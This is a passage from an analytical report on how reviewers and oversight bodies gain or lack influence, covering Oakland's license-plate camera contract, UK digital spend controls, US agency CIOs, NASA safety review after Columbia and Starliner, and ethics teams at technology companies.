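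The council attached conditions to its approval. Particle.news' *Oakland Council Approves Two-Year Flock Deal to Expand License-Plate Camera Network* lists a ban on sharing data with immigration authorities, two separate approvals for any new data-sharing arrangement, quarterly independent audits and a new call for bids within 18 months. Critics of the contract had pressed the council on data sharing for weeks, so their objections may well have led to some of these terms. Only a comparison with the commission's own recommendations would show how many came from its members.

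Eight months later the city had still not signed. In Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026), a local reporter who had been checking with the police since March explained that the council only authorises a contract, which officials then have to negotiate and sign. Without a signature, the police could not add the new cameras or connect private ones to Flock's system. The existing readers kept running, probably under an older arrangement with the California Highway Patrol. In November, Urbach reported in *Flock cameras roll even though Oakland has yet to sign contract* that the contract was still unsigned and that neither the city nor the company would say why.

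The commission's opponents won the vote, but the network did not expand, so the commission got part of what it wanted. This counts as influence only if officials held back because of its objections. The interviewed reporter did not know why they had, but mentioned other possible reasons, including that the city was waiting for the outcome of lawsuits. If the council's new safeguards depend on the contract, residents go without them until it is signed, while the readers continue to collect data.

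### What cities have tried

Three of the seven cities studied by Johnson and colleagues had created a separate AI review in response to gaps in referral. Staff who want an AI tool contact IT specialists directly, even if the tool is free or too cheap to involve the purchasing office. The specialists assess its risks and can ask the vendor for changes. Some cities then require regular monitoring or public reporting for high-risk systems.

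These reviews still depend on someone noticing the tool. One city added its AI review to the online system it already used for purchases, and an IT analyst there was "pretty confident" that the city would catch any AI that came through. Most of the other cities had no such system, so their IT staff often became involved only when a formal request for bids began. A city could also require departments to get central approval before spending on technology, as some national governments do, but a free tool wouldn't trigger that check either.

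San José's policy template gives review roles to a staff working group and an outside advisory group. The ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still sued the city in November 2025 over its own Flock license plate readers.

Cities have also tried to strengthen their position by sharing documents. The GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments that formed while Johnson and colleagues were doing their interviews, publishes the AI FactSheet for vendors and a standard Vendor Agreement. A city can attach the agreement to its contract as an addendum. It requires the vendor to have a plan for AI incidents, fix problems and give the city a way to monitor and audit the system.

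There is good evidence that cities use these documents. Many of the employees Johnson and colleagues interviewed had adopted language from the agreement, although most cities planned to take only the parts that mattered most to them. It is harder to tell whether the documents change what vendors do. Many of the FactSheets Kuehnert and colleagues examined came back without performance results.

Shared terms also don't help when nobody negotiates. Staff who sign up for a free service accept the vendor's terms, and cities that piggyback on another government's contract often do the same. But if the first buyer had included the coalition's terms, later buyers would presumably inherit them, so governments that negotiate first have some power to improve contracts for the rest.

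San Diego had bought its plate readers through an addendum to a contract with Ubicquia, which supplied the streetlight cameras. The city's board recommended a separate contract that spelled out Flock's duties to report and submit to audits. It also pointed out that the city had no professional privacy staff, so the people responsible for complying with the ordinance might lack the training to do so. Paid staff could follow purchases from week to week, which volunteers who meet occasionally cannot do, and warn the board while it could still influence a purchase.

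Cities can also change what happens when neither side has enough votes. In October 2026 five of San Diego's nine council members wanted to end the use of the readers, but they needed a sixth to override a veto by the mayor. If approval had expired each year unless a majority renewed it, those five could have ended the programme by refusing to renew. The police would then have had to win over at least one of them, perhaps by meeting the board's conditions.

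## Government coordination teams and control over other departments' spending

A coordination team that can withhold money does not depend on departments choosing to consult it. From 2011 the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) could block other departments' technology spending, and it reported savings of £1.3 billion in five years. It lost this power over most spending in April 2026, after a Treasury unit found that central approvals were slow and usually came too late to shape decisions. Chief information officers in US agencies have had a similar legal power since 2014, but many agencies have bought technology without consulting them.

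### How the Government Digital Service approved spending

The UK government set up GDS as a centre of digital expertise in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of other departments. Departments kept their budgets and signed their own contracts, but they needed approval before committing more than a certain sum.

The last version of the rules, the Government Digital Service's *Digital and technology spend control version 6*, set the threshold at £100,000 for a service used by the public and £1 million for most other technology. A department went through four steps:

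1. It entered the planned spending in an online system, along with evidence about the project.
2. The system rated the case high, medium or low for risk and importance. Low-rated cases needed nothing more from GDS.
3. Reviewers in the department, joined by GDS for riskier cases, compared the plan with the government's technology standards and considered its value for money.
4. An assurance board approved the plan, approved it with conditions or rejected it. GDS could pass the most contentious cases to a minister.

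Large projects needed approval several times, including before the department invited bids and before it awarded the contract. The department had to meet any conditions before it applied for its next approval, which gave them some force. A team with this power can hold up a benefits office's contract for an AI tool until the office has tested the tool on old applications, whereas an adviser can only suggest the test.

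### The savings and their limits

The National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2017), a review by the UK's public spending watchdog, found that the Government Digital Service (GDS) had established strong controls over spending and service design. GDS reported that the controls saved £1.3 billion, but government internal auditors gave a sample of its 2015–16 claims only "moderate assurance", because the savings were projections from business cases that nobody could confirm until the projects ended. In 2013 the National Audit Office had judged that 41% of the savings from the controls were likely to last. That judgement covers only the early years, so the lasting share of the full £1.3 billion is unknown.

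Even so, these savings are better evidence of influence than an acceptance rate is, because each request for approval records what the department wanted before GDS intervened. But departments may have padded their requests, and some would have trimmed their plans anyway in years when the government was cutting budgets.

The eight reviewers spent almost half their time on small requests, but nearly all the savings came from large ones. The table shows how they spent their time from April 2014 to October 2016 and the savings for 2015–16.

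| Size of request | Share of reviewers' time | Share of savings |
|---|---|---|
| Under £1 million | 47% | 1% |
| £1 million to £5 million | 23% | 2% |
| £5 million to £50 million | 26% | 29% |
| £50 million or more | 4% | 67% |

On these figures, a threshold of £5 million would have freed 70% of the reviewers' time and lost 3% of the savings. But GDS also used the controls to improve services, and many of the small requests were for services that the public would use. Between April 2014 and December 2016, services passed only 66% of the 283 assessments that GDS carried out against its design standard, so the assessments were evidently more than a formality. The National Audit Office found that the standards had made services more consistent.

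The controls did less to change which companies the government bought from. GDS restricted technology contracts worth over £100 million and tried to shorten others, partly to reduce departments' reliance on large suppliers. Large companies still received 94% of government spending with technology suppliers in 2015–16, less than one percentage point below their share three years earlier. GDS could refuse a large contract, but a department that split the work among several small suppliers also needed staff who could manage them.

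GDS had even more trouble getting departments to adopt its own products. In 2014 it expected more than 100 services to use Verify, its system for proving identity online, by 2016. By February 2017 only 12 did, and nine also let people log in another way. Some people found Verify difficult to use, so departments had reasons to keep an alternative. A central team with power over spending can stop a department from buying a rival system, but it cannot easily make the department redesign a service around the central one.

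Departments also tended to submit their plans late. In 2016–17, GDS had not previously reviewed 40% of the programmes and projects that reached it at the full business case stage, when most of the important choices have usually been made. GDS therefore began to review departments' technology plans covering the next 18 months instead of waiting for individual requests. The Department for Work and Pensions tested this approach from April 2017 and described it as a "real partnership" in a 2018 GDS press release. A department is unlikely to criticise GDS in such a release, but earlier notice does address the late submissions that the auditors found.

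### Weaker support from ministers

Francis Maude, the minister who introduced the controls, left the Cabinet Office in 2015. Four years later a House of Commons committee concluded that GDS had "lost its way", as Global Government Forum's *UK’s digital strategy has lost momentum, say MPs* reported. The committee blamed a lack of political leadership after Maude's departure and the loss of senior officials. It also found that GDS lacked authority, according to UKAuthority's *MPs call for shake up in digital government*.

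Maude (2021), in *Review of the cross-cutting functions and the operation of spend controls*, found that the powers of most central teams had weakened significantly since 2015, and that a cabinet sub-committee that had backed them no longer existed. The heads of these teams have to challenge senior officials in other departments, which Maude thought was hard without confidence that ministers would support them. He also argued that departments are more likely to listen to expert advice when they know the adviser can stop them from doing the wrong thing.

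This is plausible, but Maude was defending his own policy. His evidence includes the UK's fall from first to seventh in a United Nations ranking of digital government, which could also have happened because other countries improved. The National Audit Office gave a different explanation in 2017, saying that departments had pressed ahead with their own programmes and that GDS had struggled to redefine its role as it grew.

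Lack of money does not explain why GDS lost much of its say over other departments' spending. In 2015 it received £455 million for the next four years, and it kept its formal power to refuse spending.

In 2021 the government moved the controls to a separate office. In January 2025 it announced it would merge that office back into GDS, which had by then moved to the science and technology department. Trendall (2025) reports that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said GDS could still push through reforms from that department because a group of three senior ministers, including one from the Treasury, would oversee the work.

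The government soon added a requirement to the controls that departments publish records of the AI and other algorithmic tools they use, according to PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025). Departments and agencies had already released almost 30 such records in two months, after the government made publication compulsory, so the change to the spending controls cannot explain those releases.

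### Delay, box-ticking and split purchases

Delay is the strongest argument against the controls. The Office for Value for Money, a Treasury unit, reported in *Reforming the spending control and accountability framework* (2025) that departments mentioned delay more often than any other effect. The UK tax authority's eight linked programmes to modernise its computer systems and customer services went through up to 40 central approval and assurance points in total. One programme had to wait at least two months after negotiations ended before it could award a contract. Such waits can also cost money, because departments keep old systems running and suppliers charge more to cover the risk. But the 40 points belonged to several central bodies, so GDS was responsible for only part of the delay.

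The evidence on box-ticking is harder to interpret. GDS received about 2,400 cases between January and October 2025 and approved about 79% without conditions, including 757 within a day. The Office for Value for Money took this as a sign that departments' own experts were already doing the work. That may be right, but departments may also have improved their plans because they knew GDS would look at them. Either way, an approval that takes a day does little harm. Whether the controls were worth keeping depends more on the 500 or so cases that GDS did not approve unconditionally, and on how many poor plans departments changed or dropped before submitting them.

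Some of the bureaucracy came from outside the central teams. The government's *State of digital government review* describes a £90 software licence that had to go to an assurance board. The price is far below the central thresholds for ordinary software, so the organisation probably made the rule itself.

Thresholds also give departments a reason to split purchases. A department could buy a £4.5 million service through five annual contracts of £900,000, each below the £1 million threshold. To prevent this, the rules required approval whenever a project's likely cost over its whole life exceeded the threshold. Maude recalled "gaming and diversionary tactics" by departments, but gave no figures for split purchases.

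Clearer evidence shows that controls on one kind of spending can shift money into another. The *State of digital government review* found that limits on staff numbers had led public bodies to rely on contractors, who cost an average of £182,000 a year, compared with £61,000 for permanent digital staff. The limits, which were intended to save money, had probably raised the cost of some work.

### From approval back to advice

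The government removed the digital spending controls on 1 April 2026. Under the *Digital Assurance Playbook* (2026), departments must instead maintain a shared "pipeline", visible to GDS and the Treasury, of planned digital work that will cost more than £5 million over its lifetime. GDS can then offer help and question the plans, but departments approve most of the spending themselves. They need Treasury approval only if a project exceeds their spending limit or if the Treasury considers it novel, contentious or likely to have wider consequences. GDS advises on those decisions.

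GDS therefore now advises on most projects, with early notice of them, instead of approving them. This could be a reasonable exchange, because advice on an early plan may change a project more than a refusal at the end, and the new £5 million threshold lets GDS concentrate on the large projects that produced most of the savings. The tax authority's programmes would now go through two central approval points instead of up to 40.

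But GDS now relies on departments to list their projects and to take its questions seriously. The playbook warns that project teams may think the end of the controls means they no longer need reviews inside their own departments. Smaller projects can also get no central review. A public chatbot costing £400,000 would have needed approval under the old rules, but a department no longer has to put it on the central list. Unless the Treasury hears about the chatbot and treats it as novel or contentious, only the department's own reviewers will examine it.

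HM Treasury's *Reforms to the spending control and accountability framework* (2026), a letter to the officials who answer to Parliament for each department's spending, made them responsible for most of these checks. The Treasury also plans to take more part in departments' internal committees, so it may still hear about some smaller projects. Two months later, members of Parliament criticised the lack of transparency about the £26 billion the public sector spends on digital technology each year, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026). If departments cannot account for what they already spend, their lists of future projects may also have gaps.

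### Chief information officers in US agencies

The US put a similar power inside each agency, with the chief information officer (CIO), the official responsible for the agency's information technology. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, traces the role to the Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996, which required agency heads to appoint a CIO. Many CIOs still had little say over spending, because the offices that ran programmes held the budgets and could buy technology without them.

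Congress tried to change this in 2014 with the Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act (FITARA). The law gives CIOs at most large civilian agencies a significant role in budget decisions. It also bars those agencies from signing a technology contract unless the CIO has reviewed and approved it, either directly or through a process that includes the CIO. The CIO can therefore refuse a contract, but the programme office usually still holds the money and decides what to ask for. PolicyRisk's *FITARA* overstates the CIO's power when it describes this as "direct control" of technology investments.

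ExecutiveGov's *GAO* reports that auditors found 14 of the 22 agencies they examined had not involved their CIOs in approving purchase plans, although the rules required it. These CIOs had the legal power to refuse purchases but, like San Diego's privacy board, could not influence the ones they never heard about.

GAO's *Information Technology* (2018) examined how CIOs reviewed budgets at the Departments of Energy, Health and Human Services, Justice and the Treasury. All four had taken steps to adopt policies in line with the requirements, but the auditors concluded that the reviews themselves needed to improve.

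FITARA also requires yearly reviews of each agency's technology projects, with help from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). GAO found that OMB had only partly met its duty to set up a process for these reviews. OMB no longer carried out its own part, citing a lack of resources, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Weak Oversight Jeopardizes Federal IT Investments*. GAO also found that five agencies had not carried out required reviews of troubled projects. It recommended that OMB develop standard performance measures for the reviews, and recorded that OMB had no progress to report by September 2025.

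These audits show that many reviews did not happen, but not how much money they would have saved. GDS's eight reviewers handled about 500 requests a year, and departments knew that they needed an answer before they could spend. By contrast, in the US agencies that left out their CIOs, contracts could evidently go ahead without an answer from the CIO.

### The Pentagon's AI centre

The US Department of Defense set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018 to speed up the use of AI across the armed forces. The centre had money for its own projects. The Army, Navy and Air Force had to coordinate with the centre on AI projects costing more than $15 million a year, but they kept control of their own budgets.

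*The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a report by the research organisation RAND, found that the department had not given the centre the authority, long-term funding or knowledge of other units' work that it needed. Without that knowledge, the centre could not easily tell whether two services were paying for the same system, let alone persuade one to stop.

In the defence law for 2021, Congress placed the centre under the deputy secretary of defense, the department's second most senior official, and let it award up to $75 million a year in new contracts. The centre could now buy things faster and had a better route to someone who could settle disputes. But it still could not stop anyone else's contracts, so it could influence the services mainly by building something they wanted to use.

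In 2022 the department merged the centre with its data and digital teams to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which also reported to the deputy secretary. In August 2025 the department made the office report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead. This brought it closer to the officials who develop new technology but put another layer between it and the deputy secretary. The change may help with technical work, but the extra layer will probably make it harder for the office to win spending disputes with the armed services.

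### Federal AI governance boards and chief AI officers

The budget office's 2025 memorandum on the use of AI requires every large agency to have an AI governance board, chaired by the agency's deputy head or an equivalent official. Members come from areas such as technology, data, cybersecurity and budgeting. Each agency must also have a chief AI officer, and can give the job to an existing official, such as the CIO.

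Members of such a board have more power than members of most advisory bodies. If two offices disagree about an AI system, the deputy head can often settle the matter at the meeting, and the budget official can explain what changing the plan would cost. But this power comes from the members' ordinary jobs. The memorandum makes the board responsible for coordinating and governing AI use, and leaves agencies considerable freedom to decide which systems the board approves and which it only discusses.

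Under the memorandum, individual officials decide whether to grant waivers, run pilots and accept risk, and they can make these decisions after the agency has paid for a system.

The companion memorandum on purchasing calls for earlier expert advice, but it sets no general requirement that the governance board vote before an agency signs a contract. An agency can add that requirement to its own rules. Without it, the board may not learn of a purchase until someone asks permission to use what was bought.

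FITARA, the older law, may therefore provide the strongest formal control over AI purchases. AI software is information technology, so at agencies covered by FITARA the CIO must approve the contract, whatever the AI board does. A CIO who is also the chief AI officer can refuse the contract and later refuse to waive a safeguard. If someone else is CIO, the chief AI officer needs that person's cooperation to stop a purchase before the agency signs.

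Agencies must publish plans for complying with the memorandum on AI use. A plan can show that a board exists and who sits on it, but it is weak evidence that the board changes what the agency buys. The four departments that GAO examined in 2018 also had policies for their CIOs, and still fell short. Better evidence would be a sample of AI contracts that records when the board or the CIO first saw each one and what changed afterwards.

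## Safety reviewers and technical decisions at NASA

Before each space shuttle launch, NASA's central safety office had to sign a certificate that the shuttle was ready to fly. But the office could not do its own detailed analysis, and the safety staff at NASA's space centres got most of their money from the shuttle programme. In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Managers had turned down engineers' requests for pictures of its damaged wing. NASA later gave its technical reviewers separate funding and more authority. This probably made it easier for them to object, but in 2024 NASA still launched two astronauts in a capsule that soon lost some of its thrusters.

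### Safety staff who depended on the programme

Outside reviewers had been asking NASA to change this arrangement for years. After the shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a headquarters safety office with direct authority over safety work across the agency. NASA created the office but withheld the authority, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). In 1990 GAO found that the centres' safety offices got most of their funds from the activities they oversaw, and NASA did not change that either. In 2002 a task force proposed that an independent safety body hold one of three "keys" needed for a launch.

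Programmes in effect bought safety services from the centres, so a programme's budget affected how much checking it received. One division chief at the Johnson Space Center advised the shuttle programme on safety, worked for the centre and ran a pre-launch safety review for headquarters. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that he was expected to independently assess his own activities.

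The safety office's signature gave it formal authority, but it had little influence because it did no analysis of its own. Safety staff could either approve the programme's work or argue against people who almost always had more information.

### The request for pictures

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later a large piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. No camera had a clear view of the damage, so engineers wanted the US military to photograph the shuttle in orbit.

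| Date | What engineers and other staff did | How managers responded |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January | The head of the group that studies launch film asked a shuttle manager, Wayne Hale, for pictures | Hale agreed to look into it |
| 19 January | Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, asked by email whether the crew would inspect the wing | Nobody answered |
| 21 January | The team analysing the strike agreed to seek pictures, and Rocha emailed his engineering manager. A contractor's manager also asked Lambert Austin, a shuttle manager | Austin asked the Defense Department what it would need |
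| 22 January | | Hale asked the military to start planning. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, had the request stopped within 90 minutes |
| 23 January | Mission operations staff took up Rocha's concern | A flight director checked and called it "a dead issue" |
| 24 January | The team presented its analysis without a slide asking for pictures | Ham's team concluded that the strike did not threaten the flight |
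| 29 January | A headquarters safety official passed on a military offer of pictures | The head of space flight accepted it at low priority, and nobody took any |

Rocha's request went through the engineering department because the analysis team had no clear link to the people running the mission. Under NASA's procedures, the team should have become a "Tiger Team" with defined duties and a manager responsible for it, but nobody gave it that status. Shuttle managers then regarded the request as something engineers would like rather than something the mission needed.

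Before Ham stopped the request, she asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures, and they said no. Spaceflight Now's *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish* (2003) reports that she later said no formal request had ever reached her. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that Austin had told her about the approach to the military, but that she never asked the team analysing the strike whether the request had come from them.

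A contractor's manager told the team it would get pictures only if it had a "mandatory need" for them. The engineers could not show such a need because they needed the pictures to find out how bad the damage was. They had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have asked for proof that it was safe.

Managers did take advice from Calvin Schomburg, an engineer they knew well, who told them that any damage would only need repair after landing. Schomburg was an expert on the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles but not on the carbon panels along the front edge of the wing, where the foam had hit. He could speak to managers directly, while the team's 40-minute briefing was summarised in three minutes at Ham's meeting.

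The team's own analysis also wrongly found no threat to the flight. It relied on a model that engineers had tested on debris about 400 times smaller. More influence over the final judgement would therefore not have helped the engineers, but the power to order pictures might have.

Safety staff attended the meetings but raised few questions. On 22 January a headquarters safety official spoke to Bryan O'Connor, NASA's highest-ranking safety official, about possibly obtaining pictures, and O'Connor left the matter to shuttle managers. Despite his rank, O'Connor ran an office that mainly set policy and gave advice, and it had no analysis of its own to set against the managers' view.

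Pictures might not have saved the crew. After the accident, NASA worked out what it could have done if it had asked for them by 18 January, assuming that they would be inconclusive and that a spacewalk would then find the hole. Staff working around the clock could have had another shuttle, Atlantis, ready by 10 February, five days before Columbia's crew would have run out of the chemical that cleaned their air. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called this rescue "challenging but feasible". If managers had agreed to the pictures only on 22 January, little or none of that margin would have remained. Agreeing to the first request, on 17 January, would have given the crew a much better chance.

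### What the investigators recommended

The investigators objected to the shuttle programme having authority over cost, schedule, safety and technical requirements. The programme could also grant waivers, which are exceptions to those requirements. It listed 4,222 parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. Stephen Turcotte, one of the investigators, said in a FlightGlobal article by Warwick, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

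The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended two main changes:

- An independent technical authority should set the shuttle's technical standards, decide all waivers, judge which events count as anomalies and verify that each shuttle is ready to launch. Headquarters should fund it directly, and it should have no responsibility for cost or schedule.
- The headquarters safety office should command the shuttle programme's safety staff and have its own resources.

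Deciding waivers would give the technical authority an approval step over any work that broke a standard.

The investigators based these recommendations partly on organisations that already separated technical decisions from budgets. The US Navy's reactor programme had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit, independently checks US Air Force rockets before launch. Those rockets had a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. These comparisons support the recommendations but do not show how much of the difference came from independence, because the organisations also differed in equipment, money and experience.

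Separate funding would probably not have been enough to get the pictures. Rocha's engineering department was outside the shuttle programme, but he did not take his concern to the programme's managers. On 22 January he wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but did not send it because he did not want to jump the chain of command. Other members of the team told investigators they had feared ridicule if they raised contrary views. Engineers in this position also need an accepted way to go over their managers' heads.

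### Separate money, technical authority and formal dissent

NASA set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center in 2003 to independently test and analyse difficult technical problems. Headquarters funds it, so its engineers do not need a programme to pay for a study that might delay it. In Columbia's case, such a group could have questioned the use of the debris model or brought in engineers with more experience of it.

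NASA also separated technical authority from programme management, and some people would like AI developers to do the same. Senior engineering, safety and medical staff now hold this authority, and their funding comes from outside the programmes they review. They must formally agree before a programme accepts a significant remaining risk to safety or mission success. The programme manager must still accept the risk, and so remains responsible for it.

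An employee who believes a decision is seriously wrong can file a formal dissent. The employee and the manager write down the facts they agree on and their reasons for disagreeing, and take the dispute to the next level of management. It can go as far as NASA's administrator, the head of the agency. This would have given Rocha a legitimate way to challenge the refusal. But someone has to be willing to use the procedure, and higher managers have to answer quickly, since a reply after two weeks would have been too late to help Columbia's crew.

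An independent task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations it was supposed to complete before flying again, the news site BTW Media reports. NASA still launched the next shuttle in July 2005. That shuttle also lost a large piece of foam, and NASA paused flights again to redesign the tank.

### A panel that can only advise

Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test in 1967. The panel cannot refuse a waiver or stop a launch, but it reports to both NASA's administrator and Congress, which sets NASA's budget. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) draws on the panel's own fact-finding and quarterly public meetings. NASA's leaders therefore cannot keep the panel's criticism inside the agency.

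The panel's independence has not always led to useful warnings. In 1996 it reviewed NASA's plan to hand most shuttle operations to one contractor and found that the changes had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another review team warned that cost-cutting was weakening the programme's ability to manage risk. The panel may have reviewed the changes too early to see their effects. Even so, a body that meets a few times a year depends heavily on what the agency and its contractors can show it.

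### The Starliner flight

Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station in June 2024. Some of the capsule's thrusters failed on the way, and Wilmore briefly lost control of its movements. Charlie Precourt, a former shuttle commander and a member of the safety panel, said in *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* that this "could have led to loss of vehicle and crew".

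In August NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty, although Boeing had said it was confident that the capsule could carry the astronauts safely. Starliner landed safely in September, and the astronauts came home on a SpaceX capsule the following March. NASA had to decide without knowing whether the thrusters would work, so the safe landing does not show that its decision was wrong.

The decision looks very different from the one about Columbia, because NASA chose the safer option without waiting for its engineers to prove that the capsule was dangerous. That fits the view that the reforms worked, but caution was also much easier in 2024. The astronauts were safe on a space station, another company could bring them home, and NASA had more than two months to study the thrusters. Columbia's managers had a few days and assumed, without checking, that nothing could be done about serious damage.

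The panel praised NASA's handling of the mission in its annual report for 2024 (Tribou, *Watchdog panel’s annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*), but later said that NASA should have treated the incident more seriously. These judgements are compatible, because NASA could make the right choice about the return and still fail to investigate the flight properly.

NASA's own investigation was much more critical of what happened before the return. It blamed the agency's leadership and culture as well as faulty hardware, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026). Particle's *NASA Designates Boeing’s Crewed Starliner Test a Type A Mishap*, a news digest, adds that pressure to keep two companies able to carry crews influenced engineering choices. "While Boeing built Starliner, NASA accepted it and launched two astronauts to space,"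 the administrator, Jared Isaacman, said in a statement that NASA Watch's *Boeing Starliner* (2026) reproduced.

Technical authority and formal dissent both existed when NASA accepted the Starliner capsule, but they did not prevent it from doing so. The reforms therefore seem to have worked less well before the launch, when objecting would have meant delaying a programme that NASA badly wanted. Boeing also owned Starliner and was selling NASA a service. Reviewers of a privately owned spacecraft can check only what the company shows them or what the contract entitles them to see.

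NASA took 20 months to put the flight in its most serious class of mishap, which also includes the Challenger and Columbia accidents. The delay matters because the class determines how thoroughly the agency must investigate.

The panel may have affected when the public learned of the findings. Investigators finished their report in November 2025, according to Space & Defense's *NASA Releases Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation*, and NASA published it on 19 February 2026. In a letter to staff that day, which NASASpaceflight (2026) quoted, Isaacman mentioned that the panel would brief Congress within a week. The briefing gave NASA a reason to publish first, but Isaacman was a new administrator who had promised more openness, and he might have released the report anyway.

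The panel's annual report for 2025 lists technical authority among NASA's biggest challenges, along with staffing, purchasing, budgets and increasingly complex missions, according to NASA. It also calls for stronger oversight as the agency moves from spacecraft it owns to ones that companies provide, according to *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* in Military & Aerospace Electronics. NASA evidently still has trouble keeping its technical reviewers effective more than 20 years after Columbia.

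### Reviewers who are too far from the work

Reviewers with their own funding and authority can become isolated from the engineers whose work they check. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's system safety specialists were isolated from mainstream engineering and had too little influence on design. This happened while they depended on programmes for funding, so separate funding would not have solved the problem and could have made it worse.

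The Navy's reactor programme regularly moves senior headquarters staff into field posts. It also makes the engineers who set the technical requirements responsible for safety, rather than a separate office. Both practices keep reviewers' knowledge current, but people who work closely with a programme may become reluctant to criticise it. The investigators had this concern about quality inspectors at the Kennedy Space Center, who belonged to the department that prepared shuttles for launch.

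Independent review may also make managers less careful. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate puts in less effort when a superior is more likely to step in, and a programme manager might check less if a technical authority will check later. The investigators warned that extra layers of protection are not always the best choice. NASA partly addresses this by making the manager personally accept each serious risk, but two people who both have to sign can still rely too much on each other.

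Leaving the programme in charge of its own checks did not make Columbia's managers take more responsibility. After the accident, they said that engineers had been obliged to raise any safety concerns. The risk of careless managers is therefore a good reason to require their signatures alongside the reviewers', but a weak reason to give programmes back control of the reviewers' budgets.

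## Ethics teams and outside advisory boards at technology companies

Ethics staff at technology companies usually advise on other teams' products, and those teams decide what to release. Ethics teams depend on executives for their budgets and seldom have authority over product releases, whereas NASA's technical reviewers got separate funding and a formal say over serious risks after the Columbia accident. Some companies also consult outside boards, whose members can resign and speak publicly. The police supplier Axon and the AI developer OpenAI have both shelved products that their outside advisers opposed, but in each case other pressures also favoured shelving them, and Axon has since returned to one of the products.

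### Ethics teams without a product

For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at US technology companies or had done so in the previous three years. They came from eight companies, five of which had at least 80,000 employees. The interviews, held between February and July 2023, lasted 30 to 60 minutes each. All the participants had done ethics work, so the study gives only one side of their disagreements with product teams.

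One participant's team had its own engineers, designers and product managers but no product, so it had to look for product teams that would work with it. The product staff who agreed often had a personal interest in fairness. Even then, ethics staff could have trouble getting information. One product team did not give its reviewers a version that matched what customers would use, so the reviewers had to write their own programs to collect the product's outputs. Another participant said that product teams sometimes kept release dates secret.

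Ethics staff had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem puts very little burden on the product team, but fixing it may delay the launch or remove a feature that customers want. At one company, ethics staff got a fairness measure built into the system that engineers used to compare versions of a product, but a participant remarked that "having people take action on it is another" matter.

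Many participants admitted they knew little about how product teams reached their final decisions. Without that knowledge, advisers cannot calculate how often their advice is accepted, let alone how much influence it has.

Some negotiations ended in a compromise. An applied scientist described a generative AI product whose ethics reviewers wanted to restrict certain sensitive requests and answers. The product team refused because it saw that function as a selling point, but it accepted more cautious settings elsewhere in the system. Several participants thought product managers should make the final decision, since those managers also have to consider cost and whether the product is useful.

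### Launch reviews and legal requirements

Ethics staff had a stronger position where the company required a review before launch. These reviews were often optional at first, and one participant recalled "banging on virtual doors" to get teams to take part. Once senior leaders made them compulsory, named people had to approve each stage of a release. Reviewers could insist on essential changes before launch and schedule the rest for later versions. Because product teams expected the review, they had to consider possible harms in advance.

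A formal process did not always ensure that the reviewers' advice was considered. The applied scientist who described the compromise worked at a company with well-defined release procedures, but when the ethics team joined one high-priority project three months before launch, it was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

The most effective argument was that the law required a change. One participant said a single lawyer could override any amount of disagreement among executives. Ethics staff therefore tended to present their concerns as legal risks or product faults. They also gained power during crises, such as an election or a public scandal, and some of those gains lasted. During one tense period, an engineer built a way to distinguish between types of sensitive content, and the company later extended the work to sensitive content in general.

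Problems that fit none of these arguments rarely got attention. A product manager who worked on fairness said that if a fix had no legal benefit and would hurt the product's results, there was "just virtually no way" to get it done. Other participants asked for less because they expected a refusal.

Fear of being disbanded gives ethics teams another reason to be careful. One participant said their work could be "wiped out overnight", and several lost their jobs shortly before or after the interviews. Teams often chose projects that would quickly affect many users, partly to show executives that they were worth keeping. This choice is sensible for a team under threat, but it leaves out people who use less popular products.

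Ahlawat and colleagues did their interviews when layoffs were common and companies were rushing to add generative AI to their products. Teams may have gained or lost influence since. If the participants were right about the power of legal arguments, new laws would probably strengthen the teams, but mainly on the subjects those laws cover.

### Microsoft's Aether committee and Google's outside council

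An internal body can affect sales if it is close enough to the people who make them. Microsoft's Aether committee brought together senior research, engineering and legal staff to examine sensitive uses of AI. Eric Horvitz, a research director who helped lead it, said in 2018 that the company had given up significant sales because of the committee's reviews and had written limits on use into other contracts. Microsoft did not name the customers or give the amounts, so outsiders could not check how much business it had lost.

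Google announced an eight-member outside ethics council in March 2019. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and another member resigned. Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it, before it had met or could influence any decision.

### Axon's board and face recognition

Axon makes Tasers and police body cameras. In 2018 it set up an AI Ethics Board of outside experts in fields such as computer science, policing, privacy and civil liberties. The board could only advise, but Axon had agreed to consult it.

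In its first report, in 2019, the Axon AI Ethics Board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to ethically justify adding it to body cameras. According to Biometric Update's *Axon pledges not to add facial biometrics to body cameras*, the board also found problems with three uses that might seem less controversial: identifying a driver who had forgotten their licence, finding missing people and matching faces against a short list of wanted suspects.

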